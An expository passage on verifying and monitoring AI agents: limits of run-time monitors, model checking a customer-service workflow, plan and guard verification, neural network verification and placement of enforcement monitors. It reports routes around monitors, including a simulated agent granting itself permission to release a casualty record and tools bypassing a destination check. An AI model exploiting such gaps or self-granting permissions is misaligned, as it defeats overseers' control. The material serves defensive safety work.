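Pérez-Acle used every possible machine with three to five states to measure how many safe machines a crude list excludes. A list that admitted only machines without the forbidden operation included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. These machines are small enough to classify exactly, so the list excluded safe machines because it was crude, not because their safety was undecidable. For larger programs, this suggests that the company should design the list around the scripts it needs rather than exclude every script that contains a suspicious instruction.

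### What a monitor can enforce

Even if a program can recognise every violation, a monitor may have no way to prevent it. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a run enforces nothing but safety properties, the kind whose every violation shows at some finite point. There are three steps:

1. The monitor sees one run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that depends on comparing runs, such as noninterference.
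2. It cannot see the future. If the run so far violates the condition, the monitor must stop it, even if a later event might have put things right, because that event may never come.
3. It must stop a violating run after finitely many events, so every violation has to show by then.

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, so it fails this test. Stopping the agent would only ensure that Ann never gets her answer. In a similar example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

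A monitor that can only stop the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties. The rule that the agent must freeze a stolen card within 60 seconds is a safety property because it has a deadline, but stopping the agent does not stop the clock, and the card stays active. Schneider notes that a limit counted in execution steps is different, because stopping the program also stops the count. The monitor can then prevent the violation, though the user still doesn't get what they were waiting for.

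A monitor can enforce more properties if it is allowed to change the sequence of events. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They prove that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. Their definition of enforcement requires the resulting run to satisfy the property, and any run that already satisfied it to keep its meaning.

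Suppose a rule requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, and then release both. If the program never issues it, the automaton never releases the payment. The run therefore satisfies the rule even though the automaton cannot predict whether the program will issue the confirmation.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that a gate in front of an AI agent's irreversible tool calls cannot enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. The gate has to decide on each call before the next one arrives. If it lets a payment through, it cannot take it back when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which it can determine whether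 the run so far is still acceptable. Letting it replace a proposed call with another does not allow it to enforce any more properties.

Whether the company can use the stronger kind of monitor therefore depends on the action. E-mails can wait in an outbox until a later event releases them. Holding back a payment is harder if the agent needs the payment's reference number to write the confirmation, because the payment and the confirmation would then wait for each other. Ray's result also assumes that the gate's predicates are correct, and a fallible judge of "contains personal data" cannot guarantee this.

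### How much the limits matter in practice

An engineer might object that nobody writes scripts about Goldbach's conjecture, that real messages have a maximum length, and that a guard that makes very few errors is good enough. Much of this is right, and both November papers accept it.

Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem on guards does not apply to a model with a length limit. Such a model has only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists, even if it is only a table of all the forbidden ones. That table would be far too large to store, because there are about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of 1,000 characters made of lower-case English letters and spaces. For an undecidable condition, no general method can produce the exact guard from the length limit alone. But this does not prove that the guard for a particular system would require a lot of computation, and the theorem is no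 evidence that it would.

The theorem also does not set a minimum average error rate. Suppose the company wants its guard to wrongly block fewer than one message in a thousand. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what the agent writes. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else is sound and meets the target. It blocks infinitely many permitted texts, but these almost never occur. Someone would still have to classify the texts in the collection correctly, and there is no general method for doing this if the condition is undecidable.

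Pérez-Acle's simulations also suggest that difficult cases are rare unless someone looks for them. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of these did the forbidden thing within a few steps. For the longest programs, the share of unsafe ones that a test missed fell quickly as the test grew longer:

| Length of the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs missed |
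|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Tests of 128 steps or more detected every unsafe program in the sample. But confidentiality tests of every length wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the length of the program. In the longest tests, all the wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds in their two runs, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped. Random instructions are a poor model of the scripts an AI agent writes, however, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that the rates apply to such scripts.

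The main reply to the engineer is that attackers do not choose their cases at random. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss per use: the probability that the user is an attacker, times the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, times the smallest loss this causes. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least €10,000, the expected loss is at least €5 per use, however rarely the guard errs for everyone else. The bound also applies to decidable conditions, so proving that an exact guard exists does not protect a company that has installed a different one.

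Some requirements say that a system must never produce outputs with a certain meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues conclude that such requirements should instead state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given attacker. Where the company needs a requirement to hold exactly, they recommend controlling the system's actions. This seems right, though the error rate is reliable only if the attacker is described accurately.

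Pérez-Acle offers three questions for deciding whether the results on programs apply to a system. Can the agent submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time? Does the rule concern what the code does rather than its text? Must a machine be able to check the evidence for every verdict? If all three answers are yes, no gatekeeper can have evidence for both every compliant program and every violating one. Under a "never" rule, the programs that lack evidence are compliant ones. For a customer-service agent that only sends short messages, the answer to the first question is no, so the problem is the accuracy of Contains, not undecidability. If the company lets the same agent write and run scripts, the company can avoid the impossibility by setting a time limit and stopping forbidden actions as they occur.

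## Proving a condition before the system runs

No program can correctly check every script that an agent might write, but many agents work inside a much simpler workflow, with a fixed list of steps that a developer wrote in advance. Before the agent is deployed, a program can check every run that such a workflow allows, even if there are infinitely many, and prove that a condition holds in all of them. The proof is about a model of the agent, so it is useful only if the agent behaves as the model describes.

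### Model checking a six-step workflow

Suppose the customer-service agent works like this:

| Step | What happens | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent takes the next request. | Read, Write |
| Read | It opens Ann's record. | Write |
| Write | It drafts a message. | Filter, Send |
| Filter | A program removes every field of Ann's record that she has not agreed to share. | Send |
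| Send | The message leaves the company. | Start, End |
| End | The run ends. | – |

The developer added the direct route from Write to Send for simple questions, such as the opening hours, where there is nothing to remove.

Model checking is an automatic search of all the behaviours of a model for one that violates a condition. It works as follows:

1. An engineer describes the system as states and transitions, as the table does.
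2. The checker assumes that the language model may choose any step the table allows. A route that the model would take once in a million runs counts as much as one it takes every day.
3. The checker turns the negated condition into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and reaches a special state if the run violates the condition.
4. It runs the workflow and the automaton side by side and searches for a path to that special state.

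The table contains no message texts, so the condition has to refer to steps instead:

□(Send ∧ ◆Read → ●Filter)

That is, if the agent has read Ann's record, every message it sends must come straight from the filter. If the filter works, this implies the running condition for Ann. The automaton for the negated condition has three ordinary states and one for a violation:

| State | Meaning | Next state |
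|---|---|---|
| A | The agent has not read the record. | B after Read, otherwise A |
| B | It has read the record, and the last step was not Filter. | C after Filter, **violation** after Send, otherwise B |
| C | It has read the record, and the last step was Filter. | C after Filter, otherwise B |

The search covers pairs of a workflow step and an automaton state, beginning with (Start, A):

| Steps taken | New pairs |
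|---|---|
| 0 | (Start, A) |
| 1 | (Read, B), (Write, A) |
| 2 | (Write, B), (Filter, A), (Send, A) |
| 3 | (Filter, C), (End, A), (Send, **violation**) |

The checker then prints the counterexample, which is the path that led to the violation: Start, Read, Write, Send. On this path, the agent opens Ann's record, drafts a message and takes the shortcut past the filter.

To fix this, the developer reserves the shortcut for requests that need no record, adding a step called Reply that the agent can reach only from Start and that leads straight to Send. Write now always leads to Filter. But the checker finds a longer counterexample, which tests of one request per run would miss: Start, Read, Write, Filter, Send, Start, Reply, Send. Ann's record is still in the model's text when the second request arrives, so an answer about the opening hours could contain her phone number.

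Next, the developer removes Reply and the shortcut, so that every message goes through the filter. The search now reaches 11 pairs, none of them a violation, and then finds no new ones. A run of any length stays within these 11 pairs, so the condition holds for every run.

Liveness properties need a different search because a run that violates one may never end. For "every request eventually gets an answer", the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the agent never sends anything. The repaired workflow has no such loop. If the filter could return a draft for rewriting, however, the agent could alternate between Write and Filter forever, and the checker would report this even if the model would almost certainly succeed on the second try. Limiting the number of rewrites would remove the loop.

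The proof assumes that the filter recognises every field, even when it is paraphrased, and that Send is the only way out. If the agent can run a web search while drafting, text leaves the company during a step that the workflow model treats as harmless.

### How the number of states grows

The workflow above tracks one record. Suppose the company wants to track, for each customer, whether the agent has read the record and whether the customer has consented. That gives four combinations per customer. Suppose also that each tool can be idle, busy or finished. With six steps, c customers and t tools, there are 6 × 4ᶜ × 3ᵗ combinations:

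| Customers | Tools | States | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 | less than a millisecond |
| 1 | 5 | 5,832 | 6 milliseconds |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 10 | 5 | 1.5 billion | 25 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 372 billion | 4 days |
| 20 | 10 | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 12,000 years |

Engineers call this the state explosion problem. The last column applies to a checker that visits every combination one by one. Better methods may need far less time, and some checkers describe large sets of states with a single formula and pass it to an SMT solver. The running condition also allows a simpler reduction, since any violation involves just one customer. If the workflow treats all customers alike, the checker can track one arbitrary customer and assume that anything may happen with the others. With ten tools, that leaves 1.4 million states, whether the company has 20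 customers or 50,000. The reduction does not work for a rule such as "the agent reads at most ten records a day", which depends on how many customers are involved.

### Checking real workflow graphs

Developers rarely write a table of states by hand for a model checker. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts a graph of an agent's steps from its program code. The tool supports four frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and labels each step by type, such as a tool call, a language-model call or a human approval.

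Some of Agentproof's checks need only the graph. In one workflow for sorting e-mail, the developer had added a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but had forgotten to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent messages got replies, while ordinary ones stopped at the draft without an error. Agentproof reports the path to this dead end. To check rules about order, it builds an automaton and searches pairs, as in the example above.

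Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step when the policy required one. But they wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes, so these figures do not show how common such defects are in practice. Some of the ten may not have needed human approval. More usefully, the search found the one violation that ten random runs of each workflow missed, an e-mail draft that nobody reviewed, on a route that none of the runs took.

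The basic approval check also does not guarantee human approval. It requires only that the graph contain a human step somewhere, so a workflow passes even if the agent can bypass that step. A stricter optional version deletes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, which would mean that some route avoids approval. This version still depends on recognising the human steps, and for LangGraph the checking tool does this by looking for "human" in the step's name.

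One of the 15 policies shows how a check can succeed on the wrong formula. The policy is meant to ensure that deployments of new software have approval, but its formula, deploy → ◇approve, requires approval after the deployment, when it is too late. The tool's policy language has no past operators, which are the natural way to write "A before B", and Xavier and colleagues conclude too quickly that none of their 15 policies needs one.

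The tool was fast enough. Its largest search covered 24 pairs, and its structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. It treats every branch as possible, so it can produce false alarms when two branches depend on the same fact. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Plans that the agent writes itself

If an agent may call any tool at any time, its workflow graph would be a single language-model step with arrows to and from every tool. Almost any rule about the order of tool calls would fail on that graph, so checking it would not be useful. Soteria (He and colleagues) instead uses the plan that the agent writes for each request as the workflow.

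Each tool has a contract. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee in return that the tool produces a confirmation number. A plan consists of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that determine which branch to take. Here is a faulty plan for cancelling a flight:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
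3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The verifier works through the plan and collects what it knows at each point. After step 2, it knows whatever the contracts of the first two tools guarantee. It then checks three things:

- **Contracts:** The known facts must imply whatever the next tool requires.
- **Progress:** The agent must always have a next step. "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every number, so this plan passes. If the branches were "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would be stuck with a customer who booked exactly 24 hours ago.
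- **Policy:** The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path and evaluates the policy's formulas on it. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains no check that the passenger has not already flown, so the plan fails.

The error message identifies the violated rule, and the agent revises the plan. The formula requires a clean result, so the verifier would also reject a plan that ran the missing check but cancelled regardless of the result. The proofs come from Dafny, a program verifier that uses the solver Z3.

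The three benchmarks needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and each set took a few hours to write. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries when the agent could reuse sub-plans that the verifier had already approved, such as one for refunds. When it had to write each plan from scratch, 38 of 60 passed.

A verified plan is not a verified agent, though. The following table shows the share of airline tasks without a violation:

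| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan, with sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| Verified plan and run-time monitor | 100% | 100% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the verifier, but a fifth of its tasks still contained a violation, because the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it. Most of the improvement comes from the monitor, which blocks forbidden calls. The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues use to count violations, so its 100% score is almost guaranteed.

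Task success is better evidence that the plans help. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% with the best alternative. The difference was much smaller in a repeat with GPT-5.4-mini that used five runs and only three retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% there, and a monitor without plans averaged 48.0%. Each airline task also cost about 1.7 to 6.7 times as much with Soteria as with an unprotected agent.

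A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan, so a proof about the plan also covers what the agent does, provided that the contracts are correct. But strict mode also blocks harmless calls. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, the agent can't look it up because the lookup isn't in the plan.

The verifier accepts only plans without loops, which keeps the number of paths finite. It also assumes that tools meet their contracts, which is a more serious limitation. Suppose the contract for Ann's consent record specifies the current value, but the tool returns last week's copy. The plan can pass every check, and the agent can still send her number after she has withdrawn consent.

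### Proving the guard correct

A company can also verify the program that guards an agent instead of the agent itself. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a security request into a short Python function that allows or denies an action, and writes the conditions the function must satisfy. After some clarifying questions and ordinary tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove, in Hoare's sense, that the function satisfies these conditions.

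In the running example, the function could have three inputs: whether the agent has read Ann's record, whether the message contains a field from it, and whether Ann has consented. It should deny the message only if the answers are yes, yes and no. The proof covers all eight combinations of answers.

But when the agent is running, the function receives the three answers from another language model, which extracts them from the agent's text. If that model classifies "the flat above the bakery" as containing no field of the record, the function will allow the message, and the proof will still be valid. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model can get the conditions themselves wrong, so a person needs to check them.

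On a benchmark of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate to 0% with all four models tested. A simple guard that asks a language model whether an action follows the policy, without proving anything, did the same. Miculicich and colleagues also report that VeriGuard's attack success rate had fallen to 0% before they added the proof step. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proofs prevented an attack.

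Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash did complete more of their tasks with VeriGuard, 63.3% against 40.2% with the simple guard. Much of this gain probably comes from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. Agents completed 44.6% of their tasks when it only blocked the offending tool call, and 63.3% when it also told them which rule they had broken and asked for a new plan. A proof could still be valuable for a complicated policy whose function has thousands of input combinations, where tests might miss a mistake.

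None of these three systems combines a proof with everything else a company would want. A survey by Dantas and colleagues, which predates Soteria, found no single approach that was sound and complete, worked at scale, captured the meaning of the mandate and left the agent as useful as before.

### Conditions on the neural network itself

The proofs so far treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices. One could instead try to prove something about the neural network that makes them. If f is the function that the network computes, φ describes the inputs of interest and ψ the acceptable outputs, the condition is

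∀x (φ(x) → ψ(f(x)))

This has the same "if … then" form as the running condition, but x ranges over far too many numbers to test one by one.

Suppose a robot in the company's warehouse follows a line on the floor. Its network takes the robot's distance from the line, x, in metres, with negative numbers to the left, and outputs the speed y at which it should move back. The network has three neurons:

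- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is common in real networks under the name ReLU. The condition is that the speed never exceeds 1.5 while the robot is within a metre of the line:

∀x (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 → y ≤ 1.5)

The condition is true, because y is just the distance from the line and never exceeds 1. The simplest way to try to prove it is to push the range of x through the network, one neuron at a time. These are interval bounds:

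| | x from −1 to 1 | x from −1 to 0 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| y | **0 to 2** | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In the first column, the upper bound for y is 2, so the method can't prove that y stays below 1.5, but it hasn't found a violation either. The bound is loose because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require the robot to be a metre to the right of the line and a metre to the left at the same time. Each interval is correct, but the intervals don't capture how the two neurons' values are related. In a deeper network, every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and the bounds usually get looser.

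One remedy is to split the input. The other two columns each cover half of the inputs. In each half, one neuron is always zero and the upper bound for y is 1, so the condition holds for all inputs. This method is called branch and bound. It takes much more computation when many neurons could be either zero or positive. With 300 such neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, though a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups.

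Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a single number. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When one adds these, x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This proves the condition without splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

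### What the competition's verifiers handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a condition and a time limit. These are some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations. |
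| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class. |
| Power-grid controller | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted settings exceed physical limits by no more than a tolerance. |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly. |

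VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tools did not necessarily prove every condition on each network listed.

Verification can be slow even for much smaller networks trained to be easy to verify. One image classifier in the 2026 report labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the label. Across six such classifiers and 60,000 problems, 5% of attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer.

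Language models are transformers, like the small vision models in the table. Leading developers mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is around 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as either of the small transformers.

Even if this gap were closed, we would still need to state the condition to prove. The conditions in the table are inequalities between numbers. For the customer-service agent, ψ would have to mean "this message does not reveal Ann's record", and nobody can write that as an inequality over the network's outputs. The network also runs once for each piece of a message, so the condition concerns hundreds of connected runs of f.

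In the sentence classifier, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses those numbers to assign a class. To handle meaning, researchers have so far generated paraphrases of a sentence, drawn the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and used a verifier to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same class. A company could try this with paraphrases of Ann's address. But the proof does not cover the language model, and a new paraphrase such as "the flat above the bakery" may fall outside the box.

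The competition also gives reasons not to trust a verifier blindly. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Two sets of problems are mainly meant to catch faulty verifiers, for instance by including violations that are hard to find. One tool, SobolBox, reports that conditions hold based on samples, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. The runner-up, vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI system. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

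Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running program, because many verifiers model it with exact real numbers, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues therefore recompute each reported violation on a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the organisers do not count the result against a tool that reported the condition as true.

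A new version of the competition's file format should make more kinds of conditions testable. It lets a condition compare the same network's outputs on two inputs, as in "a larger input never leads to a smaller output". Noninterference needs the same kind of comparison, so in principle one could check whether changing only Ann's debt can change a small network's decision.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

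In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending proofs of this kind to powerful AI systems. Their framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A specification states which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

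Soteria has the same structure on a small scale. The policy formulas are its specification, the tool contracts are its world model, and Dafny is its verifier. The contracts describe a world of a few databases, and engineers can check the contracts by reading the tools' code.

The main objection to proving a condition in advance is that nobody can write a trustworthy world model for open-ended harms. To prove that no message from the agent will ever harm Ann, the world model would have to predict what her landlord infers from a reply, whom he tells and what they do next. If the model omits something important, Ann can come to harm even if the proof has no errors. Testing the model against past events cannot rule out such omissions, because a capable AI system may do things nobody has done before.

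Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can allow for a range of outcomes wherever people are unsure, rather than predict everything exactly, as long as the proof holds for all of them. The model also needs to cover only the setting in which the system will work. One can then compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback if they differ. Soteria has a simple version of this check. It stops the run if a tool returns a result that the tool's contract rules out, because the proof may no longer apply.

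The reply is convincing where people already understand the range of possible outcomes. In the competition's power-grid problems, for example, the designers built the power-flow equations into the network that the tools verify, so the proof accounts for the physics. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach, with electricity grids among the intended applications.

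Proof before the system runs is less convincing for effects that depend on how people react. A cautious world model would have to assume the landlord might infer almost anything from almost any reply, so only an agent that never writes to him could pass. A less cautious model would let a useful agent pass, but its assumptions about the landlord would be guesses. For such harms, the company can still prove narrower conditions, such as that every message goes through the filter.

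## Monitoring and enforcing a condition while the system runs

A proof that every message goes through the filter holds only if the running agent follows the workflow that the engineers modelled. A monitor doesn't need a model of the agent because it checks the condition at each event in the actual run, but it provides no assurance about future runs.

### A monitor built by hand

With its past operator, the running condition is

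□ ∀m ∀c (Output(m) ∧ ◆Read(c) → Comply(m,c))

A monitor could search the whole log each time the agent sends a message, but it doesn't have to. ◆Read(c) is true at an event if Read(c) is true there or if ◆Read(c) was true one event earlier, so one remembered bit per customer is enough. Consent works similarly. ¬Withdraw(c) S Consent(c) is true if the customer consents at this event, or if it was true one event earlier and the customer does not withdraw now. The monitor's whole memory is therefore two lists, one of customers whose records the agent has read and one of customers whose consent is in force:

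| Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Data from c's record reach the model | It adds c to the read list. |
| c consents | It adds c to the consent list. |
| c withdraws consent | It removes c from the consent list. |
| The agent proposes message m | For every customer on the read list but not the consent list, it checks whether m contains a field of that customer's record. |
| The run ends | It gives its final verdict. |

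Some tools, such as one that forwards an order's details to a courier, read and send data in a single call. Because ◆ includes the present event, the monitor must update its lists before checking the message.

At each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts. The condition is violated if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, satisfied if no continuation could violate it, and open otherwise. On the four-event trace from the start, where Ann has not consented to anything, the verdicts are:

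| Event | Read list | Result of the check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent reads Ann's record | Ann | – | open |
| 2. It sends m₁, "One parcel is ready for collection" | Ann | no field of Ann's record | open |
| 3. It sends m₂, with Ann's phone number | Ann | a field, and no consent | **violated** |
| 4. The run ends | Ann | – | violated |

For a "never" rule like this one, the verdict cannot become "satisfied" before the run ends, because a later message could still be a leak. A rule such as "the agent greets the customer at least once" is permanently satisfied after the first greeting, but it cannot be judged violated until the run ends.

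If the monitor can block messages, m₂ never leaves the company, and the run ends with the condition satisfied. The monitor must also delete the blocked event from its trace. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that does this for every call it rejects. Otherwise, a blocked order lookup could later count as the lookup that a refund requires.

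### Why "eventually" stays open

To check that every request gets an answer, a monitor keeps a list of unanswered requests. Because this is a liveness property, the monitor cannot reach a verdict until the run ends. Even if every request so far has been answered, another request may arrive. The monitor can report a violation only if a request is still on the list when the run ends.

Xiao and colleagues therefore divide "open" according to what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. This lets the company distinguish a run with an unanswered request from one where the agent has answered every request so far. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of each outstanding duty and records a violation if the agent does not carry it out.

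A deadline gives the monitor something to check earlier. For the rule that the agent must freeze a stolen card within 60 seconds, the monitor stores the time by which the freeze is due:

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Ann reports her card stolen; the freeze is due by 12:01:00 | open |
| 12:00:30 | The clock writes an entry | open |
| 12:01:01 | The clock writes an entry, and the card is still active | **violated** |

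A verdict at 12:01:01 comes too late to help Ann. The company could have the monitor freeze the card, or alert a member of staff at 12:00:40. It could also require the agent to freeze the card as its next action, written □(Stolen → ○Freeze). Under a rule of this form, ContrAgent prompts the agent to call the required tool and rejects any other call. But it cannot make the agent act, so if the agent does nothing more, the requirement is still unmet when the session ends.

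Programs can build such monitors from formulas automatically. One way is to turn the formula into an automaton, as a model checker does. ContrAgent instead rewrites the formula after each event, so that it always describes what the rest of the run must satisfy. With one kind of request, the steps are:

1. At the start, the requirement is □(Request → ◇Answer).
2. After a request, it is ◇Answer ∧ □(Request → ◇Answer).
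3. After the answer, it is □(Request → ◇Answer) again.

If the formula simplifies to "false", the run has violated the condition. The work per event does not grow with the length of the run. However, the program may report a violation late, because it simplifies the formula without searching for contradictions. For example, no continuation can satisfy the remaining formula ◇Refund ∧ □¬Refund, but a simple rewriting program may not detect this until the agent pays a refund or the run ends.

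### Where the monitor must sit

A monitor can enforce a condition only if it receives every relevant event, can stop the event before it takes effect, and lies outside the agent's reach. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, make the requirements precise. They prove that every action the system takes is permitted if three things hold:

- Every action that the monitor accepts passes its checks.
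- The policy permits every action that passes the checks.
- The record of each action matches what the tool actually did.

For the customer-service agent, a programming error could violate the first requirement. The second fails if Contains does not recognise "the flat above the bakery" as Ann's address. The third fails if the mail tool records a message's main recipient but not the courier who gets a copy.

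The theorem covers only actions that the system controls. Customers and the outside world can change the facts at any time, and the monitor may not detect the changes. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent is helping a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her form, and Oma then edits it, but nothing records the edit. The monitor gets the same information whether or not Oma has edited the form, so it must make the same decision in both cases, and further analysis of the log cannot reveal the edit. To detect it, the monitor needs another source of information, such as a service that reports changes to the form.

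Suppose Ann withdraws her consent by telephone and nobody logs the call. The log is the same as if she had not withdrawn it, so a monitor that must never let a leak through has to block her number in both cases. Alglave and Cousot show that the most permissive sound monitor accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in every situation consistent with the available information. Connecting the telephone system to the monitor would let the monitor accept more actions. Until then, when it gives a reason for blocking her number, it can truthfully report that it could not confirm Ann's consent, but not that she has withdrawn it.

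#### Routes around the check

A correct check does not enforce a condition if the agent can bypass it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found such a gap in their own monitor, which sits between a simulated military agent and its tools. The agent arranges medical evacuations, and one rule restricts where casualties' records may go. The monitor stopped the agent from opening a data channel to a forbidden system, but three other tools (for creating, copying and summarising records) could place a record there without passing the check. The researchers added a test that tries each such tool with a forbidden destination and requires a refusal.

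In another test, the agent needed permission to release a record and had a tool that could grant it. The agent used the tool to give itself permission, which satisfied the rule. The monitor now counts a permission only if someone other than the agent issued it. The customer-service agent would have the same loophole if it could write to the consent database. AWS Greenlight keeps the agent from altering its rules, but that would not help if the agent could alter the facts the rules depend on.

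A monitor on tool calls also misses anything the agent writes directly to the user. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, 82% of those that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. In some of these, the attacker only wanted the agent's reply to contain a particular text.

To stop an action in time, a monitor may need to work out the action's effects before it happens. The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues built applies each proposed call to a copy of its model of the world and checks the result. It then either carries out the call or discards the copy. If opening a channel would put a casualty's record within reach of a forbidden system, the monitor blocks the call, even though no record has moved yet.

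### Responses to a violation

AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced, makes the response part of the rule. Each rule has a trigger, a predicate and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The running condition would look like this:

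```
rule @protect_record
trigger SendMessage
check reveals_record_without_consent
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The language has no temporal operators, so the programmer who writes the predicate has to keep track of whose records the agent has read. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a specified action, or have the model reconsider, which makes the outcome depend on the model's judgement again.

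The company has roughly these choices when the agent tries to send m₂:

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | The agent gets an error message and can try something else. | The courier has no number, and the agent may look for another route. |
| Substitute a permitted action | A program sends the message without the number. | Someone has to write the substitute, and it may not suit the case. |
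| Ask a person | A member of staff approves or refuses the message. | The courier waits, and staff may stop reading the requests carefully. |
| Stop the run | The agent does nothing further. | Other requests in the same run stay unfinished. |

Asking a person creates work for staff, and the amount depends on the detector. The detector in the earlier example would send staff 386 questions for every 10,000 messages, and the answer to about half would be yes.

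Stopping can also do harm. If the agent has charged a customer for a new flight but not yet issued the ticket, ending the run leaves the customer without either the money or the flight. *AgentLTL* raises this problem and compares two responses on seven models, which had to follow procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. "Block-and-warn" blocks a bad call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Compliance is a weighted share of the rules that the agent followed:

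| | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean compliance of the seven models | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Models with their best score | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Models with their worst score | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Soft-block did badly because ending a run leaves the agent no chance to recover. Warnings helped the weaker models most, and two of the strongest did slightly worse with them.

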